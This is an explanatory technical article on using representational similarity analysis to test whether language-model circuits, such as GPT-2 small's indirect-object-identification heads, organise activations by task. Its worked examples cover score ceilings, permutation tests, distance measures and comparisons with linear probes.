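# Representational similarity analysis as a test of whether a circuit's layers organise information by task

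## What it means for a circuit to organise information by task

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a statistical method that compares two systems by the similarities among each system's responses to the same inputs. Neuroscientists developed it to compare brain recordings with computer models. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, now apply it to language models. They can use it to test whether a circuit, a small part of a model that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour, organises information by task. A circuit does this if its layers represent inputs similarly when those inputs share a task or the property a task depends on.

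### The parts of a circuit

A transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Its layers then compute further vectors from these, and each intermediate vector is called an activation.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of how the layers fit together. Each token position has a residual stream, which is the running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added to it so far. The stream itself does no processing. A layer "reads" from it by applying a linear map to the current sum, and "writes" to it by adding a result back in. The summed vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

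Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks both add vectors to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to each token up to and including the current one, mixes vectors from those tokens according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can study one head's contribution separately. An MLP block is a small nonlinear network that works on each position separately.

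The standard example of a circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues treated the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

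The circuit they found has 26 heads, including three main groups. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When the researchers disabled the heads outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's margin between the two names.

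That account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP blocks running, and in early checks the model could not do the task at all when they removed every MLP block after the first layer. A claim about "the circuit's layers" is therefore often a claim about some attention heads at a certain depth.

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but the task is still used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the task as attractive because the right answer is a single token and the sentences vary along controlled dimensions such as names, places and objects. This controlled variation also suits similarity analysis, because researchers can state in advance which sentences should resemble one another.

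### Similarity structure

An activation with 768 entries is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe brain regions the same way, with one dimension per neuron and one point per stimulus, and hold that the geometry of the points defines the nature of the representation. Neuroscientists record that geometry in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), a table of the distances between every pair of points. Researchers working on language models often record similarities instead, in a similarity matrix.

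Suppose two IOI sentences have John giving something to Mary, so the answer is Mary, and two have Mary giving something to John, so the answer is John. In each case, one sentence is set at a store and the other at a park. Of the six possible pairs of sentences, two share an answer and two share a place. If a head's outputs are organised by answer, they will be closer together for the two pairs that share an answer than for the other four. If they are organised by place, they will be closer together for the two pairs that share a place. The table of distances shows which is the case without anyone having to interpret individual coordinates of the head's output.

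The toy example uses only two names, so the answer is Mary whenever the repeated name is John. Grouping by the answer therefore looks the same as grouping by the repeated name, and a real experiment would need more names to tell them apart.

Distances also survive a rotation of the coordinates, which is why they allow comparison between systems whose units don't correspond, such as recorded neurons and the units of a network. Even within one model, the coordinates are partly arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation could change every number in an activation, but it would preserve the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. A table of Euclidean distances or of cosine similarities (which depend only on the angles) would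 therefore stay the same.

Two tables over the same inputs have the same rows and columns, whatever systems they come from, so a researcher can correlate them entry by entry. One of the tables can represent a hypothesis, such as "sentences with the same answer are alike", instead of data from a network or a brain.

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed the method to avoid the problem of matching units, and demonstrated it by relating fMRI responses in two visual areas of the brain to a range of computational models. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used it to relate neural networks' representations of English sentences to syntax trees. Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox meets blackbox*, used it to compare several language models with one another and with brain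 scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, used the method to follow the word vectors of two models across 339 training checkpoints.

### Task variable and task identity

The phrase "task-specific structure" covers two separate questions. The first is whether a layer groups the inputs of a single task by the task variable, the property the task depends on. In IOI, this could be which name is the indirect object. The second is whether a layer groups prompts from several tasks by task identity, with requests for an antonym in one group and requests for a plural in another.

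Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, give an example of grouping by a variable within one kind of sentence. They generated sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" and took the vector that BERT, a language model from Google, computes for the verb in its last layer. The subject is "doctors", but "cars" is nearer to the verb, though it has no grammatical tie to it. They tested whether the verb vectors grouped by the subject or by the nearer noun.

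Lepori and McCoy built three sets of reference vectors, each combining an existing vector for the verb with one for a noun: the subject, the other noun in the sentence, or a random noun absent from it. They then correlated the distances among BERT's vectors with the distances in each reference set. The correlation was 0.524 for the subject set, 0.478 for the other noun and 0.440 for the random noun. This order held consistently over repeated samples, so the subject influenced the arrangement of BERT's vectors more than the other, nearer noun did. The differences are modest, though, and the random noun's score suggests that much of the match comes from the verb, which all three sets share. Lepori and McCoy expected none of the sets to fit well in absolute terms and based their conclusions only on the differences.

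Testing whether a circuit represents task identity requires more than one task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used 1,050 prompts covering seven relations, including antonym, synonym, translation and singular to plural. Each prompt gives a few worked examples of one relation (hot → cold, big → small), then a new word whose counterpart the model must supply. Every relation appears in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. For each attention head, the researchers tested whether prompts with the same relation produce more similar outputs than prompts with different relations, regardless of format. The comparison does not depend on whether two prompts share an answer.

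A positive result on the task variable is not evidence about task identity, and vice versa. A head that wrote one fixed vector for every antonym prompt and another for every plural prompt would group prompts perfectly by task identity, but its output would carry no information about whether the answer is "cold" or "small". A head that copied names, writing the same vector for "Mary" in any task where Mary is the answer, would group IOI sentences by answer but would not distinguish IOI from other tasks about names. The choice of inputs can also limit which question an experiment can address. In a set of only IOI sentences, every pair shares the task, so task identity cannot explain any difference between pairs.

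### Containing, organising and depending

A researcher can make three different claims about a component and a piece of information: that the component contains the information, that the information organises the component's activations, and that the model's output depends on it.

A component contains information if some procedure can recover it from the activations, usually a linear probe, which is a simple classifier fitted for the purpose. For the component to organise its activations by that information, the information must also account for which activations lie close together. Kriegeskorte and Kievit illustrate the difference with two drawings of dark and light dots. In one, the dots form a single cloud that a straight line can divide into dark and light. In the other, they form two separate clumps. A linear classifier succeeds on both, but the tables of distances between dots look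 quite different.

In a study of human vision, Brouwer and Heeger found colour information in V1, an early visual area of the brain. But the arrangement of the colours matched the way people perceive them only in V4, a later area.

Neither claim establishes that the model uses the information. *Representational Evidence*, an undated online guide to such methods, gives a reason specific to transformers: the residual stream accumulates what earlier layers wrote, so a variable can remain readable long after it last mattered. A probe might show after layer 8 that the indirect object is a male name, even if no later component uses that information. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a working standard among neuroscientists under which an activity pattern counts as a representation only if information can be reliably decoded from it and it has a causal effect. The same caution applies to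 RSA scores. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which ranks heads by how strongly their outputs group problems by abstract pattern, warns that its criterion does not prove causal use.

Testing dependence means changing something inside the model and watching the output. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another. Opiełka and colleagues start from an intact prompt, in which hot goes to cold and big to small, and a corrupted one, in which house goes to cold and eagle to small, so that the antonym relation disappears. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, overwrite a single head's output with its average output from intact prompts, and compute

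effect of the head = P(right answer, head overwritten) − P(right answer, head left alone)

with both probabilities taken on the corrupted prompt. A positive value means that this one head's output moves the model towards the right answer.

Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, inserting activations from matching sentences with three unrelated names into runs on ordinary IOI sentences. If a head matters, replacing its activations reduces the margin between the two names. The researchers also confined each replacement to chosen routes through the model, a refinement they call path patching, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

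Ablation removes the contribution of a component, such as an attention head. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's usual average output. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set, in their case the sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging removes what varies across that set, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. Mean ablation within one task can therefore reveal dependence on the task variable while leaving intact a signal shared by all the task's prompts.

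A component can contribute to a task even if knocking it out has little effect. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying.

Interventions can also show the direction of a head's effect on the answer, which similarity cannot. The IOI circuit includes Negative Name Mover Heads, which attend to names much as the Name Movers do but write in the opposite direction and so lower the score of the right answer. Reversing the sign of every vector in a set doesn't change the distances or cosine similarities between them. A head whose outputs were exactly the negative of a Name Mover's would therefore have the same similarity matrix, and it would take patching or ablation to show that one pushes the model towards "Mary" and the other away from it.

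## How the test is run on a circuit

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging evidence about circuits, explains how to run RSA on a circuit in its page *E03 — Representational Similarity Analysis*. The page covers two tasks. For indirect object identification (IOI), it tests whether prompts with the same indirect-object name have similar activations. For subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose the verb form that fits the subject ("the doctors are", "the doctor is"), it tests whether prompts group into singular and plural.

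The recipe is a proposal, with formulas, a script and rules for interpreting the scores, but no results. It does not specify how many prompts to use or at which token to record the activations. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit, which reviews the evidence from ablation, patching and the heads' weights, contains no RSA scores either.

### Prompts, token position and component

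The prompts have to vary in the task variable, and also in other ways that the task variable doesn't predict. An IOI set might have 200 prompts, 20 with each of ten names as the indirect object. Each name should also appear equally often as the repeated name, and with the same places and objects. Word order should be balanced across names too. If John gives the drink, the answer comes first in "When Mary and John went to the store" and second in "When John and Mary went to the store". If the answer usually came first when it was Mary and second when it was another name, a head that responded only to word order could score well on the name hypothesis.

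For subject-verb agreement, a useful prompt has a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The doctors by the cars". Making each noun singular in half the prompts and plural in the other half gives four combinations. If both nouns always had the same number, a hypothesis about the subject would make the same predictions as one about the nearer noun. For a sense of scale, an example agreement experiment in Mechanistic Validity's *B — How to Write a Verdict Statement* runs GPT-2 small on 200 held-out sentences from a 2016 dataset by Linzen, though it uses a different method.

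In IOI, the natural position to record is the final "to", where the model predicts the name and the Name Mover Heads write their output. Every prompt has the same word there, so the word can't explain why some activations are more alike than others. A test of the Duplicate Token Heads would use the second "John" instead, but the token there is the repeated name, so even an unprocessed residual stream would group prompts by that name. Agreement has a similar problem, because the last token before the verb is often the nearer noun, and its own vector can encode that "cars" is plural.

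The recipe's script tests one layer at a time, but the same test works on a single attention head. Researchers usually label heads by layer and number, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, with both counts starting at zero. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 are Name Mover Heads, and testing a claim about them requires a separate score for each head's output.

### From activations to a score

Let h_i be the component's activation on prompt i. The recipe's example command uses cosine distance:

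d(i, j) = 1 − (h_i · h_j) / (|h_i| × |h_j|)

Here h_i · h_j is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and |h_i| is the length of the vector h_i. The distance is 0 for two activations that point the same way, 1 for two at right angles, and 2 for two in opposite directions.

The distances between n prompts form a table with n rows and n columns. The diagonal compares each prompt with itself, and the upper half repeats the lower half, so the test uses only the n(n − 1)/2 entries below the diagonal, or 19,900 pairs for 200 prompts. Including the diagonal would inflate the score, because each prompt is identical to itself and shares every property with itself.

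The hypothesis matrix has an entry for each of the same pairs. For IOI:

m(i, j) = 0 if prompts i and j have the same indirect-object name, and 1 if they don't

For agreement, the entry is 0 if both subjects are singular or both are plural, and 1 otherwise. Opiełka and colleagues use similarities instead of distances, so their hypothesis matrices have 1 for pairs that match and 0 for the rest. Both conventions give the same score, but comparing a distance matrix with a similarity matrix would reverse the score's sign.

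A hypothesis can also predict degrees of similarity. In one of Papadimitriou and Prince's hypothesis matrices, two words have a distance of 0 if they share both a part of speech and a dictionary tag, 0.25 if they share only the part of speech, and 0.5 if they share only the tag.

The last step is to correlate the two lists of entries, usually with Spearman's correlation. This replaces each entry with its rank in its own list, gives tied entries the average of the ranks they occupy, and computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks:

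ρ = Σ (a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (b − b̄)² )

Here a is a pair's rank in the activation table, b is its rank in the hypothesis matrix, the bars mark averages, and the sums run over all pairs. The formula uses only ranks, so the hypothesis has to predict which pairs are closer than others, but not by how much.

A cross-layer version of the procedure uses no hypothesis and instead correlates each layer's table with every other layer's. This shows where in the model the arrangement of the prompts changes, but not which property the arrangement follows.

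### A worked example

Suppose a component processes four prompts, one for each combination of task (antonym or plural) and format (open-ended or multiple choice). The table below gives invented similarities for the six pairs of prompts, with ranks in brackets.

| Pair | Similarity | Same task | Same format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open, antonym choice | 0.8 (6) | 1 (5.5) | 0 (2.5) |
| Plural open, plural choice | 0.7 (5) | 1 (5.5) | 0 (2.5) |
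| Antonym open, plural open | 0.3 (4) | 0 (2.5) | 1 (5.5) |
| Antonym choice, plural choice | 0.2 (3) | 0 (2.5) | 1 (5.5) |
| Antonym open, plural choice | 0.1 (2) | 0 (2.5) | 0 (2.5) |
| Antonym choice, plural open | 0.0 (1) | 0 (2.5) | 0 (2.5) |

The average rank in each column is 3.5. For the task hypothesis, the numerator is 12, and the two sums under the square root are 17.5 and 12. The task score is therefore 12/√210, or 0.83. For the format hypothesis, the numerator is 0, so the format score is 0.

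The component is sensitive to format. Among the four pairs that differ in task, the two with the same format have higher similarities (0.3 and 0.2) than the two with different formats (0.1 and 0.0). The format score does not reflect this because the same-task pairs, which are the most similar of all, count as different-format pairs and cancel out the effect.

A partial correlation can correct for this by asking how well one hypothesis fits after allowing for another:

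format score given task = (ρ_F − ρ_T × ρ_TF) / √( (1 − ρ_T²) × (1 − ρ_TF²) )

Here ρ_F and ρ_T are the format and task scores, and ρ_TF is the correlation between the two hypothesis matrices. In the example, ρ_TF is −0.5, because no pair shares both task and format. The format score given task is then 0.85, and the task score given format is 0.96. The component organises prompts by both properties, but more strongly by task.

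In an IOI experiment, the hypothesis that a layer groups prompts by indirect-object name has many possible rivals, including grouping by repeated name, place or word order. Two prompts whose answer is Mary also both contain the word "Mary", so another rival should treat any two prompts that share a name, in any role, as similar. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) call it "a very low bar" to show that a hypothesis explains some of the variation, since many hypotheses will, and they recommend comparing several.

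Partial correlation controls only for the rival hypotheses that the researcher includes. It also can't separate hypotheses whose matrices are identical, such as "same answer" and "same repeated name" in a two-name IOI set.

### Testing a score against chance

A permutation test checks whether a score could easily have arisen by chance. It shuffles the task labels among the prompts, rebuilds the hypothesis matrix from the shuffled labels and recomputes the score. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of labelings, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one.

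There are 24 ways to shuffle four labels, but only three distinct ways to divide four prompts into two pairs. In the example, these three divisions score 0.83, 0 and −0.83. The p-value is therefore 1/3, and no activations could make it lower.

Nili and colleagues ask for at least seven stimuli, because six have only 720 possible orders, and their software requires 20. More are needed when the hypothesis sorts prompts into classes, since many orders then give the same matrix. Six prompts can be split into two equal classes in only 10 ways, and eight prompts in 35. Twenty can be split in 92,378 ways, which is enough for the test.

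The test shuffles the prompts' task labels rather than the entries of the hypothesis matrix, because shuffling the entries can produce arrangements that no set of labels could. In the example, there are 15 ways to choose which two of the six pairs count as "same task", but 12 of them are impossible. One of these puts the open-ended antonym prompt in the same task as both the multiple-choice antonym prompt and the open-ended plural prompt, while putting those two in different tasks from each other. Shuffling the entries would lower the p-value to 1/15, or about 0.07, but this would not be stronger evidence, because the decrease comes from counting the impossible arrangements.

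The similarities between pairs of prompts are not independent. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of sighted and blind people, explains that each similarity depends on two activity patterns, each of which also affects every other similarity involving it. With 200 prompts, one unusual activation affects 199 of the 19,900 similarities. Treating them all as independent would make a correlation of about 0.014 significant at the usual 5% level.

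That study shuffled the labels of its matrices 10,000 times. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* shuffled the within-category and between-category labels of its pairs 100,000 times. Extra shuffles make a p-value more precise, but they don't make the pairs independent.

If the prompts come in several formats, the researcher should shuffle task labels only among prompts in the same format. Otherwise the shuffled groupings will mix formats in ways that the real grouping does not.

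Shuffling tests whether a hypothesis has any relation to the activations. It can't show whether one hypothesis fits better than another because, as Nili and colleagues point out, it simulates the case where there is no relation. To compare two hypotheses, they suggest a bootstrap, which draws new sets of stimuli at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes both scores each time. They warn that the basic bootstrap is slightly optimistic.

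With a 0/1 hypothesis, the researcher also has to leave out pairs made of two copies of one prompt. The copies are perfectly similar and always share a class, so these pairs raise the score. Mechanistic Validity's *D — How to Choose an Instrument* suggests recomputing a measure on 100 random halves of the prompt set, which avoids copies.

### The highest score a hypothesis can reach

The task score of 0.83 in the example is the highest this hypothesis could reach, since both same-task pairs already rank above all the others. It can't reach 1 because the hypothesis matrix contains only two values, which produces tied ranks, while the six similarities are all different.

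Mechanistic Validity doesn't mention this ceiling in its recipe. The derivation below and the figures that follow from it are a separate calculation, based on the definition of Spearman's correlation.

Let q be the share of pairs that the hypothesis marks as matching. In the best case, those pairs take all the top ranks. If there are many pairs, their ranks can be treated as spread evenly between 0 and 1. The matching pairs then have an average rank of 1 − q/2, and the others have an average of (1 − q)/2. The difference is always 1/2, whatever the value of q, which makes the covariance between the ranks and the 0/1 hypothesis q(1 − q)/2. The standard deviation is √(1/12) for the ranks and √(q(1 − q)) for the hypothesis. Dividing the covariance by both gives

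highest ρ ≈ √(3q(1 − q))

With k classes of equal size and many prompts in each, about 1 in k pairs match, so q ≈ 1/k and

highest ρ ≈ √(3(k − 1)) / k

| Number of equal classes | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.38 |

This is a problem for the recipe's rule that a score above 0.7 means a layer's geometry strongly reflects task structure. The rule can work for agreement, which has two classes and a ceiling of 0.87. But an IOI set with five or more equally common names can't score above 0.7, however well the activations group by name. A set with two names can, but it can't show whether the activations group by the answer or by the repeated name. Only sets with three or four names avoid both problems. Even a perfect head couldn't score above 0.7 in Opiełka and colleagues' experiment, which has seven classes.

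Papadimitriou and Prince don't expect high scores from simple 0/1 hypotheses either, though for a different reason. A very high score would mean that the vectors encoded little besides one basic relation, such as part of speech. They therefore compare scores across hypotheses or stages of training and give little weight to the absolute values.

Dividing a score by its ceiling makes it easier to interpret, because the result equals 2A − 1, where A is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair is more similar than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. A score of 0.35 gives an A of about 0.84 on an IOI set with ten names, but only about 0.70 on an agreement set. A threshold on A would at least have the same meaning for both tasks.

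The ceiling applies only if no two similarities are exactly equal. A head that wrote one fixed vector for every singular subject and another for every plural subject would produce only two similarity values and score 1. The slightest variation within each group would break those ties and could lower the score to 0.87 with no meaningful change in the head.

Ties also distort comparisons between hypotheses, because Spearman's correlation tends to score a hypothesis that predicts ties higher than one that makes finer predictions. Nili and colleagues show this with simulated data for which they know the correct matrix. Two simplified matrices that only sort stimuli into categories score higher than the correct one under Spearman's correlation. The correct matrix scores highest under τ_a, a version of Kendall's correlation that counts how many pairs of entries fall in the same order in both matrices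 being compared.

Kendall's version is slow to compute on large tables, so *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) proposes ρ_a instead, the average Spearman score over all ways of breaking the ties. This makes the comparison between coarse and fine hypotheses fair, but it lowers the highest possible score. For a 0/1 hypothesis, that maximum is the square of the figure in the table, or about 0.75 for two classes and 0.37 for seven.

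### Distance and centring

Cosine distance ignores the lengths of the activations, but Euclidean (straight-line) distance does not. This can matter for attention heads, which may write almost nothing on some prompts. Euclidean distance places those near-zero outputs close together. Cosine distance compares only their directions, so small and possibly meaningless differences in direction count as much as they would between longer outputs.

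Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. Suppose four activations are (11, 0), (9, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). The first two point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, the highest of any pair. Centring subtracts the mean of the four, (10, 0), from each, which leaves (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first two now point in opposite directions, so their similarity is −1, tied for the lowest. Centring doesn't change the Euclidean distance between them, which is 2.

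Real activations often share a large component that hardly varies from prompt to prompt, as the four in this example do, so a researcher who uses cosine distance should check whether centring changes the result. A drawback of centring is that the average depends on the prompt set. If most prompts come from one task, the average will lie near that task's activations.

Correlation distance, a common choice in neuroscience, subtracts from each vector the average of that vector's own entries, then computes the cosine distance. Rotating the activations can change this average, so it can change the correlation distance, though it leaves cosine and Euclidean distance the same. There is still a case for using correlation distance on GPT-2's residual stream, because GPT-2's layers subtract the same average before they process the stream, so the average doesn't affect what they compute.

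A few very large entries in a vector can dominate a distance even if they have little effect on the model's behaviour. Papadimitriou and Prince therefore ranked the entries within each vector and compared the ranks. They got nearly identical results when they repeated some of their experiments with Euclidean and cosine distance. Repeating experiments this way is a useful check for any RSA study, but distances that agree on word vectors may disagree on the outputs of attention heads.

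### Head outputs and the residual stream

A score for "layer 9" could describe what layer 9 adds to the residual stream or everything in the stream after layer 9. Opiełka and colleagues write the relation between the two as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + MLP_ℓ + Σ a_ℓj

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, MLP_ℓ is the output of that layer's MLP block, and the a_ℓj are the outputs of its attention heads. If layer 9 added nothing at all, the stream would have the same score after layer 9 as after layer 8. A high score on the residual stream therefore shows that the prompts group by name at that depth, but not that any component at that depth is responsible.

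The recipe allows for this in part. It reads high scores across many layers as a sign that the residual stream is passively preserving the task structure, and it reads a drop from one layer to the next as a major transformation. But a drop doesn't mean that the layer removed anything. If the stream holds x_i before the layer and the layer adds y_i, the new dot product between two prompts is

(x_i + y_i) · (x_j + y_j) = x_i · x_j + x_i · y_j + y_i · x_j + y_i · y_j

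If the added vectors are much longer than the old ones, the last term dominates and the prompts will group by whatever the layer added, even though the sum still includes the vectors that carried the name.

To test the layer itself, a researcher can take the difference h_ℓ − h_(ℓ−1) or score each head and MLP block separately. To test only the circuit's part of the layer, they can add the outputs of just the circuit's heads.

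A single attention head's output can be recorded at two points. Each head in GPT-2 small computes a 64-entry vector, which an output matrix then turns into the 768-entry vector that the head adds to the residual stream. The matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so the two vectors can give different distances between prompts. The 768-entry vector is the better choice for a claim about what the head contributes to the rest of the model.

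### Controls for a claim about a circuit

Suppose heads 9.9 and 9.6 both score 0.4 on "same indirect-object name". These scores distinguish the circuit only if the other heads in layer 9 score lower. All twelve heads in the layer read from the same residual stream, so if the stream already carries the name in a form that is easy to copy, heads with no role in the task may pass it on too. The circuit's heads must be compared with others at the same depth, because heads in the first few layers have much less processed information to read, and almost any later head would seem unusual beside them.

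Mechanistic Validity's guide to choosing instruments doesn't discuss RSA, but it includes a suitable statistic, the AUROC for circuit membership. This is the probability that a randomly chosen head from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen head from outside it. A value of 0.5 means the score doesn't distinguish the two groups.

Some of the control heads, which lie outside Wang and colleagues' circuit, might belong to an alternative circuit. The case study in Mechanistic Validity cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who found other sets of heads that reproduce the model's IOI behaviour about as well as the original circuit. If heads from such a set scored as high as the Name Mover Heads, the result would count against the claim that only the original circuit organises its activations by name, but not against the claim that it does so.

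The guide also calls for random and untrained baselines. An untrained model has the same architecture but random weights, so any score it reaches comes from the prompts and the architecture, not from learning. This could plausibly happen in IOI, where prompts with the same answer share at least one word. Papadimitriou and Prince add a baseline for the hypothesis by randomly reassigning the words in one of their groupings, while keeping the number of groups and the size of each the same.

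Using RSA to find the heads in the first place creates a further problem. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so about seven would pass a 5% significance test even if none of them grouped prompts by name. The highest-scoring heads will usually include some that scored well by chance on that set of prompts, and their scores on the same prompts will be too high. Neuroscientists call this reuse of data double dipping. Researchers can avoid it by selecting the heads on one set of prompts and reporting their scores on another, preferably with new names and sentence templates. They should also use the first set to choose the layer, token position and distance measure.

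A researcher with only one set of prompts can adapt the permutation test by recording the highest score among all 144 heads after each shuffle, then comparing the best head's unshuffled score with those maximums. This gives a valid p-value for the best head, but its score will still be an overestimate.

Wang and colleagues chose the heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit for their effect on the model's output, so RSA scores for those heads would not have the selection bias that comes from choosing heads by their RSA scores. Repeating the analysis on new prompts would still test whether the scores hold for other names and sentences.

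## How RSA differs from a linear probe

A linear probe tests whether a component's activations contain information about a property, while RSA tests whether the property organises them. The two methods can give opposite results on the same activations. Training a probe searches for any direction that separates the classes, however small the differences along it. Standard RSA fits no parameters, and a direction affects the result only as much as it contributes to the distances between activations.

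### How a probe works

A probe that distinguishes antonym prompts from plural prompts computes a score for each activation h:

s(h) = w · h + b

The linear probe predicts "antonym" if the score w · h + b is positive and "plural" if it is negative, where h is the activation vector. Training adjusts the weights w, one for each entry of h, and the constant b until the predictions match the known labels of the training prompts as closely as possible. With more than two classes, the probe computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new prompts.

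A linear probe has to be tested on new prompts because a probe with enough weights can fit almost any labelling of its training prompts. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries, so a probe can fit any labelling of 200 prompts, even a random one, as long as no prompt's activation is a linear combination of the others. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the task.

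Test prompts can also share words with the training prompts. Suppose a probe classifies the indirect object in an IOI sentence as a man's or a woman's name, and the same ten names appear in training and testing. The probe could reach perfect accuracy even if the layer encoded only which name it is, because it could learn separately whether each of the ten is a man's or a woman's name.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure this kind of memorisation. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, using 39,832 sentences and 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is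 its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task, but it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units made memorising harder and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

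Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have produced higher accuracy because a probe can identify words more easily there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this design is unnatural and rewards pure memorisation, because the control task gives a word like "love" a single tag even though it can be a noun or a verb in English. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its real accuracy. It ranked worst of the probes compared on selectivity, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from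 the probe. A layer that identifies each word clearly makes any labelling of words easier to learn, so low selectivity can partly reflect the layer.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now design them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In RSA, the equivalent control shuffles task labels only among prompts in the same format.

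For the probe of men's and women's names, the matching control would assign each of the ten names to one of two groups at random. A linear probe would probably learn the random grouping too, so selectivity would be near zero. Using many more names and testing the probe on names it has not seen would fix this.

### Four activations

Suppose a component represents four prompts with two numbers each. The first is 10 if the prompt is open-ended and −10 if it is multiple choice. The second is 1 for an antonym prompt and −1 for a plural prompt. The Euclidean distances are:

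| Pairs | Distance |
|---|---|
| Same format, different task | 2 |
| Same task, different format | 20 |
| Different task and format | 20.1 |

A linear probe can decode the task perfectly by giving the first number a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. But RSA gives the task hypothesis a score of 0, because same-task pairs rank in the middle by distance, farther apart than same-format pairs and closer together than pairs that share neither task nor format. The format hypothesis scores 0.87.

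Multiplying the second number by 20 makes it 20 or −20. The same probe still works, since no sign has changed. But the three distances become 40, 20 and 44.7, and the RSA scores swap to 0.87 for the task and 0 for the format, even though the component carries the same information as before.

The scores swap because a squared Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences in each coordinate. Before the multiplication, a difference in format adds 400 to the squared distance and a difference in task adds 4. After it, a difference in task adds 1,600.

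As in the earlier worked example, the task can score 0 even when it has a real effect. A partial correlation that controls for format gives the task a score of 1, but that result relies partly on the difference between 20 and 20.1, which a little noise would hide. The score of exactly 0 also depends on having only one prompt for each combination. With many prompts scattered closely around each of the four points, the task would score between about 0.2 and 0.4, and the format would still score 0.87.

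Both methods fail when the prompts are arranged differently. If the antonym prompts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the plural prompts are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each task occupies opposite corners of a square. No straight line separates the tasks, so the best linear probe gets three of the four prompts right. Same-task pairs are 2.83 apart and different-task pairs are 2 apart, so the RSA score is −1. The two numbers still determine the task, because their product is 1 for every antonym prompt and −1 for every plural prompt. A probe with a hidden layer could learn this rule, and so could one of the model's MLP blocks.

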